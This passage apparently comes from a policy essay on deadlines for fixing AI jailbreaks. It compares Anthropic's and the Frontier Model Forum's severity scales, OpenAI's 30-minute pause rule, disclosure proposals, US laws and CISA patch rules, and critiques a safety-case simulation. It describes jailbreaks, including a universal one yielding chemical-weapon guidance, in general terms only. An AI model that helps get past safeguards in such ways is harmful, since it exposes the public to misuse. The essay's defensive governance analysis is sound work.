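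In February 2026, version 3.0 comprehensively rewrote the policy and dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development in certain circumstances. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic now separates what it intends to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of its plans for reducing risk, and Risk Reports that outsiders are to review. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the policy as keeping the stricter safeguards in place for all of Anthropic's models. But he calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because the company can change the contents at any time.

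The roadmap does contain dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), an archive of past goals, includes one to build an internal system for finding jailbreaks by 1 January 2027, which the company completed almost three months early. Goals like this commit Anthropic to building better defences, but they don't limit how long a particular failure of those defences may last. The Risk Reports, which Mowshowitz says are due every three to six months, are also too infrequent to serve as a limit, although version 3.3 of the policy, from May 2026, adjusts how the company updates its assessment of individual models between reports. Version 3.1 had already clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate. That freedom is useful if the company wants to act, but it gives outsiders no commitment to hold the company to.

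OpenAI was also rewriting its framework in August 2026, as its models approached or crossed thresholds first set out there, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. At the same time, OpenAI described an internal rule that comes much closer to a full correction commitment than anything Anthropic has said about jailbreaks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes automated systems that watch what models do during training and testing, and aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

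| | Trigger | Window | Required result | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's plan of October 2024 | Monitoring or the reward programme detects a new jailbreak | None | A patch, with retrained and tested classifiers | Adjust "the model's prompting to reinforce safety constraints" |
| Anthropic's statement of June 2026, for the most severe jailbreaks | "confirmation of severity" | None; the company will "immediately begin" | "preliminary mitigations" | None stated |
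| OpenAI's internal rule of August 2026 | An alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary | 30 minutes | Staff establish that the alert is false | Pause the activity |

OpenAI's rule combines severity with a deadline. Only the most serious alerts trigger the half-hour limit, and staff do not have to repair anything in that time, because they must stop the activity if they are still unsure. However, the rule covers models that misbehave during OpenAI's own work, not customers who misuse a released model. A developer might refuse to extend it to customers mainly because pausing a public model would interrupt the work of people who had done nothing wrong, while pausing an internal experiment mostly delays the developer's own research. Lack of monitoring is becoming less of a reason to refuse. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports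 that by November OpenAI was monitoring its models across most external uses as well as internal ones.

### Anthropic's severity scale

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It has five levels: CJS-0 for informational findings, CJS-1 to CJS-3 for low, medium and high severity, and CJS-4 for critical jailbreaks. The scale is exponential, so each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The draft covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

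A reviewer gives the jailbreak four scores. The first, capability gain, measures how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what he could with other tools, including other AI models. A jailbreak gets the top score of 4 if the model's answers match an expert's work or greatly speed it up, and their misuse would have severe consequences. Mostly wrong output scores lower because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work. The second score, breadth, depends on how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works for.

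The other two scores concern how soon someone could use the jailbreak. Ease of weaponisation is high if someone who knows the technique can turn it into a working attack with little effort or skill. Discoverability is high if the technique is already public, and zero if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted researcher is keeping it secret.

The reviewer adds up the scores to get a provisional level, which Anthropic can then raise but not lower. It might raise the level because the jailbreak has revealed one exceptionally dangerous flaw in widely used software, because the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with other unrepaired ones, or because no repair is likely soon. If the capability gain is zero, the reviewer stops scoring and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

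Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Suppose a jailbroken model had discovered it that month, before any other tool could. The model would have matched or beaten the best human experts on a flaw with severe consequences, which would justify a 4 for capability gain. If the jailbreak worked only for this flaw, it would score 0 for breadth, and if the researcher who found the jailbreak told only the developer, it would score 0 for discoverability. The total would be 4 plus its score for ease of weaponisation. Because the flaw was hard to discover and present in a huge number of systems, Anthropic would also have good grounds to raise the level.

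Suppose someone uses the same jailbreak to find Log4Shell today. Every security scanner already detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model has done the same thing in both cases, and only the attacker's alternatives have changed.

Rating a jailbreak under this rule can also take a lot of work. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a technique that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. To find out whether this gave attackers anything new, Anthropic tested whether eight other models, including two from OpenAI and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. All eight could, and several less capable models could find the same flaws. On that evidence the technique would score zero for capability gain and rate CJS-0, though Anthropic didn't publish a formal score. Anthropic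 promises to act immediately on the worst jailbreaks, but only once it has confirmed how severe they are, and it has set no time limit for this kind of comparison.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which several companies could use in place of their own scales. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* notes that the framework is strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, though it could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the framework. Both use the same four questions and measure capability gain against the tools that exist at the time. They differ mostly in how they define the ends of each range.

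| Score | Anthropic's draft | The forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | From 0, nothing beyond existing tools, to 4, expert-level help | From 0, nothing beyond existing tools, to 3, about what the model could do without safeguards |
| Breadth, or scope | 0 if the technique works on a single flaw | From 0, one action or target, to 3, at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of weaponisation, or deployment | Low if it takes skilled prompting and many attempts; high if it works almost at once | From 0, an expert must steer the model, to 3, a novice can automate an attack |
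| Discoverability | From 0, months of specialist work or a secret kept by a trusted researcher, to a full score for a public technique | From 0, great expense, special access or special equipment, to 3, anyone can look it up |

The forum groups the scores for capability gain and scope as severity and those for deployment and discovery as likelihood, then adds the two groups together to reach a rating from low to critical. Suppose a researcher spends heavily on computing time to find a jailbreak that makes a model discover new flaws and write malware about as well as it would without safeguards. The jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain and 3 for scope. It scores 1 for deployment because an expert still has to guide the model through most of the work, and 0 for discovery because it was so expensive to find. If the reviewer adds all four scores, the total is 7 out of 12. If someone then posts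 the jailbreak online with a program that runs it automatically, the deployment and discovery scores rise to 3 each and the total becomes 12.

A developer that rated the jailbreak once and put it in a queue would miss this change. It could avoid this by re-rating open jailbreaks at regular intervals, or by assuming from the start that any secret technique will soon become public.

The forum gives its highest score for capability gain to a jailbreak that gives an attacker roughly the abilities of the unprotected model. That score is also useful for a safety case like that of Clymer and colleagues, because it is close to the worst case in their argument, where all the safeguards suddenly stop working. Anthropic bases its highest score on a comparison with human experts, so a moderately capable model could lose all its protection without reaching 4 on Anthropic's scale.

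Both scales borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* suggests that AI developers have come to a conclusion security teams reached years ago. A shared scale lets a developer, a customer and a government official discuss a jailbreak without first arguing about what "serious" means. It also helps a developer decide what to fix first, which is one of the forum's aims according to Kumari's *Explained*, a guide for the Indian newspaper Business Standard.

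Anthropic's draft sets no time limit for any level. Neither Kumari nor Tom's Hardware mentions a time limit in the forum's framework, though both describe its scoring in some detail. The forum advises against relying on version 1.0 yet and is taking comments until 21 December 2026.

### From a rating to a limit on risk

The total expected harm from a jailbreak depends on how dangerous it is and how long it goes unfixed. A severity scale measures only the danger. If a developer classifies a jailbreak as "critical" and starts work immediately, the public knows that the danger is great and that a fix is under way, but can't estimate how much harm the jailbreak will do before the fix is ready.

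An example using Anthropic's exponential levels shows what a time limit would add. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each level is four times as serious as the one below, that a CJS-4 jailbreak adds $1 million of expected damage for every day it goes unfixed, and that the developer will accept $1 million of expected damage from any one jailbreak.

| Level | Expected damage per day | Expected damage over 30 days | Days until damage reaches $1 million |
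|---|---|---|---|
| CJS-1 | $15,625 | $0.5 million | 64 |
| CJS-2 | $62,500 | $1.9 million | 16 |
| CJS-3 | $250,000 | $7.5 million | 4 |
| CJS-4 | $1 million | $30 million | 1 |

The third column supports the developers' complaint about a single deadline. Thirty days is stricter than necessary for a CJS-1 jailbreak and allows 30 times the acceptable damage from a CJS-4. But the complaint supports setting four deadlines, one for each level, as the last column shows. Without any deadline, the damage from a jailbreak at any level above zero has no upper limit. The constant daily rate is a simplification, since an attacker may need weeks to prepare before doing any damage. A developer could allow for this by lengthening the deadlines.

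Rating jailbreaks one at a time can also miss their combined risk. In the worked example from the Clymer safety case, the model with its safeguards added $20 million of expected damage a year, and the threshold T was $50 million. A CJS-1 jailbreak that adds $15,625 a day adds about $5.7 million over a year. Six of them open at once would bring the annual total to roughly $54 million, putting the deployment over the threshold even though none was rated higher than "low". This could easily happen if reports came in faster than engineers could handle them and they always handled the worst first.

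Adding the six together may overstate the danger. If they all unlock the same behaviour, an attacker who has one gains little from the others, but the developer also gains little from repairing five of the six. Either way, the developer has to estimate the risk of the whole deployment. Anthropic's draft lets reviewers raise the level of a jailbreak that becomes worse in combination with others, but it does not require anyone to add up the risk from jailbreaks that are merely open at the same time.

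The rule about capability gain could also leave a shared weakness in place. Suppose two companies' models can both write a certain kind of malware after a simple jailbreak, and no other tool can. Each company tests the other's model, finds that it offers the same help, and scores its own jailbreak zero. Fixing one model would achieve little, but fixing both would remove the danger. Clymer and colleagues face a similar problem, because they compare each model with a world that lacks only that model. The forum does state that a jailbreak scored zero isn't necessarily harmless, and that developers should handle it through their usual policies.

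### How developers could answer

A developer might reply that the severity scale wasn't designed to set deadlines. Anthropic describes its draft as a starting point for discussion and accepts that any scoring method will be imperfect. If a reviewer can't reliably tell a CJS-2 from a CJS-3, allowing 16 days for one and 4 for the other gives a false impression of precision. It would be reasonable to test the ratings on real jailbreaks for a while before attaching obligations to them.

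The developer's better argument concerns jailbreaks that nobody knows how to fix. In its draft, Anthropic recognises that some jailbreaks exploit a fundamental ability of the model and will take a long time to patch. Any deadline short enough to protect the public from these would force the developer to restrict access to the model, for defenders as well as attackers. Whether that is worth doing depends on how severe the jailbreak is, so the developer would rather decide when one is found.

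A restriction need not cover the whole model. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company could promise that if a CJS-4 jailbreak is still open after a day, it will send every request in the affected category to the older model until it fixes the jailbreak. Defenders would temporarily get worse help with some of their work, but other customers would hardly notice. The company could make this promise without predicting how long the repair will take, and could limit it to the highest severity levels, where reviewers are least likely to confuse a serious jailbreak with a trivial one.

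Attaching deadlines to severity levels would also change how people assign the levels. At present, a company loses little by rating a jailbreak as critical. If that rating meant restricting a profitable product the next day, its reviewers would be under pressure to choose a lower one. Anthropic's rule that nobody may reduce a provisional level would help only if reviewers assigned the four underlying scores honestly. One of these, capability gain, can set the level to zero by itself, and it depends on which other models the reviewers choose to test and how hard they try. Judgements of severity can differ widely, as the technique that Amazon reported shows. Anthropic's tests would put it at the bottom of the scale, while the US government had considered the same report serious enough to impose export controls on the model.

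## The case for deadlines set and enforced from outside

A developer that sets its own deadline also decides when the countdown starts, how serious the problem is and whether the repair is good enough. The developer loses money if it restricts its model, while most of the harm from a late correction falls on other people. Supporters of outside deadlines conclude that the developer should not decide how long a correction may take.

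An outside body could take over some of these decisions from the developer. It could record when a report arrived, rate the danger, set the number of days allowed for the repair, or punish a developer that missed the deadline. The main AI proposals and laws cover some of these tasks, but none sets a number of days.

### Two proposals

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue from their own experience of reporting jailbreaks. Gleave says that even though he has contacts at many developers, the companies dispute the severity of his organisation's findings and don't guarantee action. Researchers without his contacts may get less. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to SpaceXAI, the developer formerly called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. This is one man's account of one company, and SpaceXAI may have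 acted without telling him, but he knew of no outside body that could ask the company what it had done.

The two writers take their remedy from software security. Since 1988 a coordination centre, CERT/CC, has received reports of software flaws, arranged repairs among the affected companies and published advisories afterwards. Researchers traditionally agreed to keep a flaw secret for a few months, after which they could publish it. This embargo works as a deadline, because the company knows the flaw will become public whether or not a repair is ready. The confidentiality agreements in AI reward programmes remove that pressure. Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological and nuclear risks bars participants from discussing even repaired jailbreaks without the company's consent. Its newer programme for cyber jailbreaks lets researchers publish only after coordinating the timing with the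 company.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a repair or a set disclosure period. They also want developers to publish their criteria for judging severity and, ideally, to let researchers appeal to an independent expert. If a company overruled the expert, a senior leader would have to approve the decision, and published statistics would include it.

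Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports all year round and grade them by a common standard. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, allow "reasonable time to fix", and publish repair times for each model. The proposal doesn't set a number of days. It describes the clearinghouse as a basis for mandatory time limits, which some other body would presumably have to impose.

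Even without a number, the clearinghouse would improve on a deadline that a company runs itself, because the company could not move the starting date if the clearinghouse logged each report. A developer that starts its own correction window gains time by being slow to acknowledge a report, and it may also have a legal reason to be slow. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of known risks could help people suing the company for negligence.

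Embargoes are more dangerous for jailbreaks than for software flaws, however. When a researcher publishes a flaw in a web server, the server's owner can install a patch or disconnect the machine, but the potential victims of a published universal jailbreak can't change the model and depend on the developer to protect them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would therefore keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential. That makes publication safer but reduces the pressure on the company, which would face embarrassment rather than a wave of attacks.

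An early version of such a system already exists. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. It still depends on developers choosing to take part.

CNAS would give the government a larger role, through the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US body that tests AI models. The two would meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. They would also run a permanent process for handling jailbreak reports. Officials would reproduce each attack, try it on other companies' models, rate its severity and decide when the public could safely learn of it.

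The rating would depend on how many kinds of request the jailbreak works for, how dangerous the answers are, how many people could obtain the technique, and whether it works only for a single exchange or throughout a long autonomous task. The response could be a patch, a broader repair of the safeguards, identity checks on users or the end of public access. To reduce the damage while the developer worked on a repair, the government could also protect the likely targets, for example by helping to secure systems threatened by a newly unlocked kind of cyberattack.

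CNAS would have an outsider judge the danger, but it would not set a deadline. Its rule is that higher risk calls for a "stronger, swifter response". A developer would know who would decide, but not whether it had two days or two months to act, and the public would have no guaranteed limit on the delay.

The plan's main advantage is that officials would test a claim before acting on it. In the dispute over Claude Fable 5, the government relied on a report from what it called a "highly credible trusted partner", while Anthropic complained that it had received only "verbal evidence". If officials had first reproduced the jailbreak, both sides could have argued about the same result.

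### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main laws on frontier AI in Europe and the United States set deadlines for reporting an incident, but no fixed number of days for correcting a deployment.

| Law or code | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for reporting | Fixed deadline for correction | Must a developer follow its own framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | None | Only through its commitments as a signatory |
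| California, SB 53 | In force | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent threat | None | Yes, if it is a large developer |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None | Yes, if it is a large developer |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties begin 1 January 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None | Yes, if it is a large developer, from 2028 |

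The European Union comes closest to giving an outsider power over corrections. Its AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk to report serious incidents and the measures they take to address them (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*). The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is meant to help companies comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest statement so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers. However, signing the code is voluntary, and companies can show compliance by other means.

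The code's reporting deadlines depend on the harm. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the two-day deadline for critical infrastructure starts once a company knows, or has reason to suspect, that its model caused a serious disruption. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, gives the deadline for a cybersecurity breach as five days. A company could report on time and still take months to fix the problem.

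According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand information, obtain access to models and have models recalled. A recall is a correction that an outsider imposes, but the Commission has no timetable for ordering one. A developer with an unrepaired jailbreak therefore can't tell whether or when the Commission will step in.

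The American state laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of the heavier duties fall on companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue. California's law came first, and New York and Illinois followed its general design. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, California's bill sets no particular standards for safety disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

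The two later laws differ slightly on when the reporting period starts. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires a developer to report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred "or" of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer that learned the facts in May but made its formal determination in June could argue that the later date counts. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* leaves out the formal determination, so a developer can't extend the deadline by delaying it.

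A larger difficulty for correction commitments is the definition of an incident. In New York and Illinois, a jailbreak is not in itself a critical safety incident. The definition that best fits misuse is harm resulting from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single event. Suppose in March 2028 someone posts a universal jailbreak that gets a model to give expert help with biological weapons, and the developer confirms it the next day but takes four months to repair it. If nobody is harmed in that time, the developer has no incident to report. If an attacker uses the model's help to seriously injure 60 people, the developer has 72 hours to tell the state. In the Clymer safety case, by contrast, the developer would have started work when it forecast that the risk would reach the threshold.

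Many cyberattacks seem to fall outside the definition. Both states' laws cover a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal who directs a jailbroken model through each step of an attack is supervising it, however much damage the attack does. So these laws probably would not have required anyone to report the kind of jailbreak that led to the dispute over Fable 5, or most attacks that used one.

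### When a developer's own deadline becomes law

The state laws offer an indirect route to a binding deadline. California was the first to require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, and New York and Illinois have the same requirement. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds, applies safeguards and responds to critical safety incidents, but it need not include any dates. If a developer promises to bring risk below a threshold within 30 days, however, that promise becomes enforceable. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the attorney general could sue a company that had not restricted its model by the deadline.

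The penalty is small for companies of this size. In New York and Illinois, it can't exceed $1 million for a first violation or $3 million for each later one. A company that barely qualifies as large takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum first fine is less than one day's revenue. Both states charge $1,000 a day for failing to file a required disclosure statement, but neither provides a daily penalty for a late correction. Private citizens can't sue under either law.

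A developer can also change its framework without anyone's approval, though it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days if the change is material. A company 25 days into a 30-day deadline for correcting a deployment could therefore extend the deadline to 90 days and explain the change afterwards. The explanation might be embarrassing, and the company can't lawfully make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, but the law would not hold it to the original date.

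From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets access to the materials it reasonably needs, reports any material departure from the law's requirements, and can't have a financial interest in the company. An auditor could discover that a company had missed its own correction deadline, though perhaps ten months later. Illinois also protects safety employees who report a violation of the Act, and one of them could raise the alarm before the deadline passed.

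The states' published reports would not tell the public much about how quickly developers make repairs. New York, from 2028, and Illinois, from 2029, will each publish a yearly summary of incidents, with the information anonymised and combined. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want figures for each model, so that customers and regulators could see which developers make repairs quickly. New York's new AI office could collect some of this information, because it can consider requiring more detail about what happens after an incident.

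MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes an earlier version of the bill that would have barred a developer from releasing a model if the developer itself found an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act contains no such ban. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amendments aligned it with California's law. A fixed correction window, such as 30 days, would answer her complaint better than the ban, because it is more specific than "unreasonable risk".

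A newer bill would have the state set minimum standards for developers' frameworks to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk, according to LegiList's summary, *S 10456* (2026). These standards might include a limit on how long developers can take to correct a deployment, although the summary doesn't mention one. The bill went to committee in May 2026.

### An existing system of repair deadlines

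US federal civilian agencies already work under repair deadlines set by an outside body. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues binding operational directives to them. In 2021 it began a catalogue of software flaws that attackers were known to have used, and ordered agencies to fix each one within a specified time.

In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a directive that requires agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and allows them to defer the others. Agencies now have three days to repair the most dangerous flaws. VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* lists the other limits as 14 days, 60 days and, for the least serious flaws, the next scheduled upgrade. For three-day flaws, agencies must also investigate whether an attacker has already got in, according to the security company Tenable.

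CISA sets the limit by asking four questions, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov: whether the affected system is open to the public, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue, whether an attacker can fully automate the attack, and how much control a successful attacker would gain. If each question has two possible answers, there are 16 combinations, which matches the 16 levels Tenable describes.

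This change partly supports developers who object to a single deadline, since CISA also found it useful to separate urgent repairs from minor ones. But unlike Anthropic's draft scale, the directive still sets a deadline in days for most of the flaws it ranks.

CISA's questions would need only small changes to work for jailbreaks.

| CISA's question about a software flaw | A similar question about a jailbreak |
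|---|---|
| Is the affected system open to the public? | Can anyone with an ordinary account use the model? |
| Have attackers already used the flaw? | Has anyone used the jailbreak to cause harm? |
| Can an attacker automate the whole attack? | Does the jailbreak work with a ready-made prompt or program? |
| How much control would the attacker gain? | How much of the help that safeguards normally block does the model give? |

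An outsider could answer the first three questions with little access to the company, except where evidence of misuse exists only in the company's logs. The fourth would require testing, but less than comparing the model with every rival would. CISA also decides what goes into the catalogue, so an agency can't escape a deadline by rating the flaw as less serious.

The comparison is limited because CISA's deadlines apply to organisations that use software, whose main task is usually to install a repair that the software's maker has already written. An AI developer would first have to invent the repair. It could then repair the model for every customer at once because it runs the model itself, an advantage over makers of ordinary software. A fair deadline for a full repair might therefore be longer than three days, with a much shorter deadline for restricting access to the dangerous abilities.

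It is also unclear how much deadlines alone achieve. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the 2021 directive required agencies to report their progress, but CISA did not penalise those that missed a deadline. An agency that repaired a flaw on time may have done so because of the deadline, the reporting or fear of an attack. The new directive requires agencies to write enforcement procedures into their policies, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, but six months is a short time to judge the results. An AI developer also has a stronger reason to delay than a government department does, because it earns money from the service it would have to restrict.

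CISA's system shows how a government could reach private companies without a new statute. The directive doesn't apply directly to contractors, but agencies must check whether their contracts need to change. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, went further by making matching rules mandatory for those services by 7 December 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). A government that buys access to AI models could similarly write a correction deadline into the contract and stop paying a developer that missed it, which might matter more to the company than a $1 million fine. Ordinary customers would benefit only if the developer corrected the model for everyone.

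### Objections and replies

Developers can fairly object that a legal deadline would be too rigid because repair times vary so much. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google considers disclosure programmes unsuitable for jailbreaks, because repairs require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They disagree with Google because some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. If Google is right about even some jailbreaks, developers would sometimes be unable to meet a deadline for the repair itself.

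Making restricted access the default action avoids most of this problem, as it does in a voluntary commitment. It also helps to keep the length of the deadline out of the statute. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendments the following March, and the law takes effect in 2027. By contrast, CISA could replace its old deadlines with one directive. A legislature could require that a deadline exist and let an agency set and revise it, with extensions for developers that have already contained the danger. Extensions would reintroduce some discretion, but the company would have to ask for more time instead of taking it.

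Regulators may not know enough to choose sensible deadlines. New York has placed its AI office in the Department of Financial Services, and incident reports in California and Illinois go to emergency management agencies. None of these agencies has long experience testing language models. An official who doesn't understand a jailbreak may demand an unnecessary shutdown or accept a patch that doesn't fix the problem. Outside experts can help, but they would have to work much faster than the reviewers who spent three months on Google DeepMind's safety case.

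CNAS partly answers this by giving the technical work to CAISI and the National Security Agency. An agency can also set a limit on how long the public should bear a given risk without knowing how to repair a model. But it does need to know whether the risk has come down, which requires people who can try the original jailbreak and close variants on the repaired model. A state without such people could still penalise a late report, but it would have to take the company's word that the correction deadline had been met.

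Users bear some of the harm from an error. A developer facing a legal penalty would have even more reason to block harmless requests along with dangerous ones. A government can also go too far. The US order that took Fable 5 offline affected every customer, although the reported jailbreak may have offered attackers nothing new.

This is a good reason for a proportionate response, but not for leaving the decision to the company. Rules written in advance could have limited the first step to the affected cyber requests and required officials to reproduce the jailbreak before doing anything broader. Without such rules, the government could still act, and it used an export control that nobody had designed for jailbreaks. A developer that opposes fixed deadlines may therefore get less predictable outside control.

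Outside bodies would create a security risk of their own. A clearinghouse that stored working jailbreaks for several companies' models would be an attractive target, and sharing each report with every affected developer and agency would mean that more people could leak it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose identity checks for people who submit reports and secure storage for shared data. The clearinghouse could reduce the risk further by telling most recipients only which model is affected, how severe the problem is and when it was reported. Those details would be enough for an agency to see that a deadline has passed, although its testers would still need the jailbreak itself to check a repair.

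## Does harm take longer than correction?

A correction window keeps risk below the threshold only if it closes before risk gets there. Every commitment of this kind therefore has to meet the same timing condition:

time to detect + correction window ≤ time to threshold

The time to threshold runs from when the safeguards fail to when the added risk passes T. If that takes 90 days and the developer needs 20 days to notice the failure, it has 70 days left to correct the deployment, so a 30-day window is short enough. If risk passes T after 25 days, a 30-day window is too long even for a developer that notices the failure immediately.

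The developer chooses the correction window, but the time to threshold depends mostly on how long attackers' projects take and how many are already under way. Whether one month is short enough therefore varies from case to case. Clymer and colleagues accept that a month would be too slow if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days, but they think it could be short enough if a novice has to put in months of work.

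A developer that acts on forecasts can sometimes start its correction before risk has risen much. But nobody can forecast the day someone will publish a universal jailbreak, so the condition also has to hold for sudden failures.

### The "what if" simulation

Clymer and colleagues estimate the time to threshold by simulating a deployment in which all safeguards suddenly stop working. The simulation takes its inputs from their uplift model, including the success curves with and without safeguards. The developer also picks the day a universal jailbreak appears.

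The program gives each attempt a random start date and then works through the deployment one day at a time. Until the jailbreak appears, an attacker's chance of success rises along the slower curve, the one for the safeguarded model. He then moves to the faster curve, starting at the point that matches the chance he has already reached. Suppose a novice has worked with the safeguarded model for 40 days when the jailbreak appears, and has a 0.2% chance of success, which he would have reached in two days without safeguards. The program then treats him as two days into an attempt without safeguards, and ten days later as twelve days in.

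For each day, the program multiplies every attacker's chance of success by the probability that the attempt ends that day, then adds up the results and converts the total into a yearly rate of damage. Clymer and colleagues combine many runs into a single curve. With the safeguards working, the curve rises for many months after release, as the first attackers finish their projects, and then levels off. The jailbreak makes it climb quickly to a higher level. With their example inputs, it passes T three months after the jailbreak appears.

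They conclude that a window of one month is short enough. This would leave the developer up to two months to notice the jailbreak under the timing condition. However, the three months come from example inputs and aren't an estimate for any real model or threat. Different inputs could give three weeks or a year.

### Mistakes in the pseudo-code

The pseudo-code in the paper's appendix appears to count some of an attacker's progress twice. It takes his chance of success after the jailbreak from the faster curve, then adds the chance he had before the jailbreak. But his starting point on the faster curve is already set to match that earlier chance. If the novice above gains 0.1 percentage points a day without safeguards, his chance ten days after the jailbreak should be 1.2%, but the pseudo-code gives 1.4%. On the day of the jailbreak, it gives 0.4% instead of 0.2%.

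This mistake overstates risk, so the simulated deployment reaches T too early. A window that passes the faulty test would also pass a correct one, but the error could still badly mislead a developer. In the worked example for the uplift model, doubling every attacker's chance raises total expected damage from $40 million to $80 million a year and the added risk from $20 million to $60 million, which is over the threshold on the first day. The developer would conclude that no window was short enough.

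A second error could understate the risk. The pseudo-code calculates the probability that an attempt ends on a given day from the number of days since the deployment began, when it should count from the start of the attempt. If the jailbreak appears on day 400 and hardly anyone persists with a project for 400 days, the program gives almost no weight to any attempt, and its risk estimate is close to zero. The published curve levels off instead of falling towards zero, so the program that produced it probably counted days from the start of each attempt. That program may not contain the double count either. A simulation built from the pseudo-code would need both lines corrected.

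### What the simulation assumes and leaves out

One of the simulation's three assumptions is that the assistant behaves exactly like the unprotected version once its safeguards fail. This is cautious, since a real jailbreak may leave some requests blocked.

The simulation also assumes that an attacker's progress depends only on the model and on the chance of success he has already reached. But someone who has equipped a laboratory and lacks one crucial answer may have almost no chance until the jailbreak supplies it, and may then finish within days. The simulation would have him progress as slowly as a beginner with the same low chance, so it could overestimate the time to threshold.

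The remaining assumption is that the jailbreak doesn't change how many attempts people make or when they make them. Any newcomers would still need time to carry out their projects, but people who had given up could return with half the work done.

In the simulation, the developer also never corrects the deployment, and the jailbreak stays available until the end of the run. The curve therefore shows when risk would pass T if the developer did nothing. It doesn't establish that risk would stay below T if the developer acted after a month, because attackers keep what they have learned. With a universal jailbreak, the novice in the worked example can collect his 50 answers in ten days. If he then needs 80 days in a laboratory, blocking the jailbreak on day 30 won't stop him from finishing on day 90, so the rate of damage could keep rising after the window closes.

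Clymer and colleagues limit this problem by assuming that novices aim for a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more. In their example, experts put the useful maximum at three a day. That is plausible for questions that come up during the work, such as why a step has failed, but less plausible for instructions that an attacker can save for later. Attackers have a good reason to save as many as possible if they expect the developer to block the jailbreak soon.

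A developer could test this by adding a step to the simulation that moves every attacker back to the slower curve on the day the window closes, then checking whether risk still passes T at any later date. The time to threshold would then have to mean the time until the last moment when a correction can still prevent the crossing, which could come weeks before the crossing.

### A gradual rise and a sudden one

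Two invented examples show how much the way risk rises matters. Both start from the figures in the worked example, where T is $50 million a year and the model adds $20 million with working safeguards and $180 million without them.

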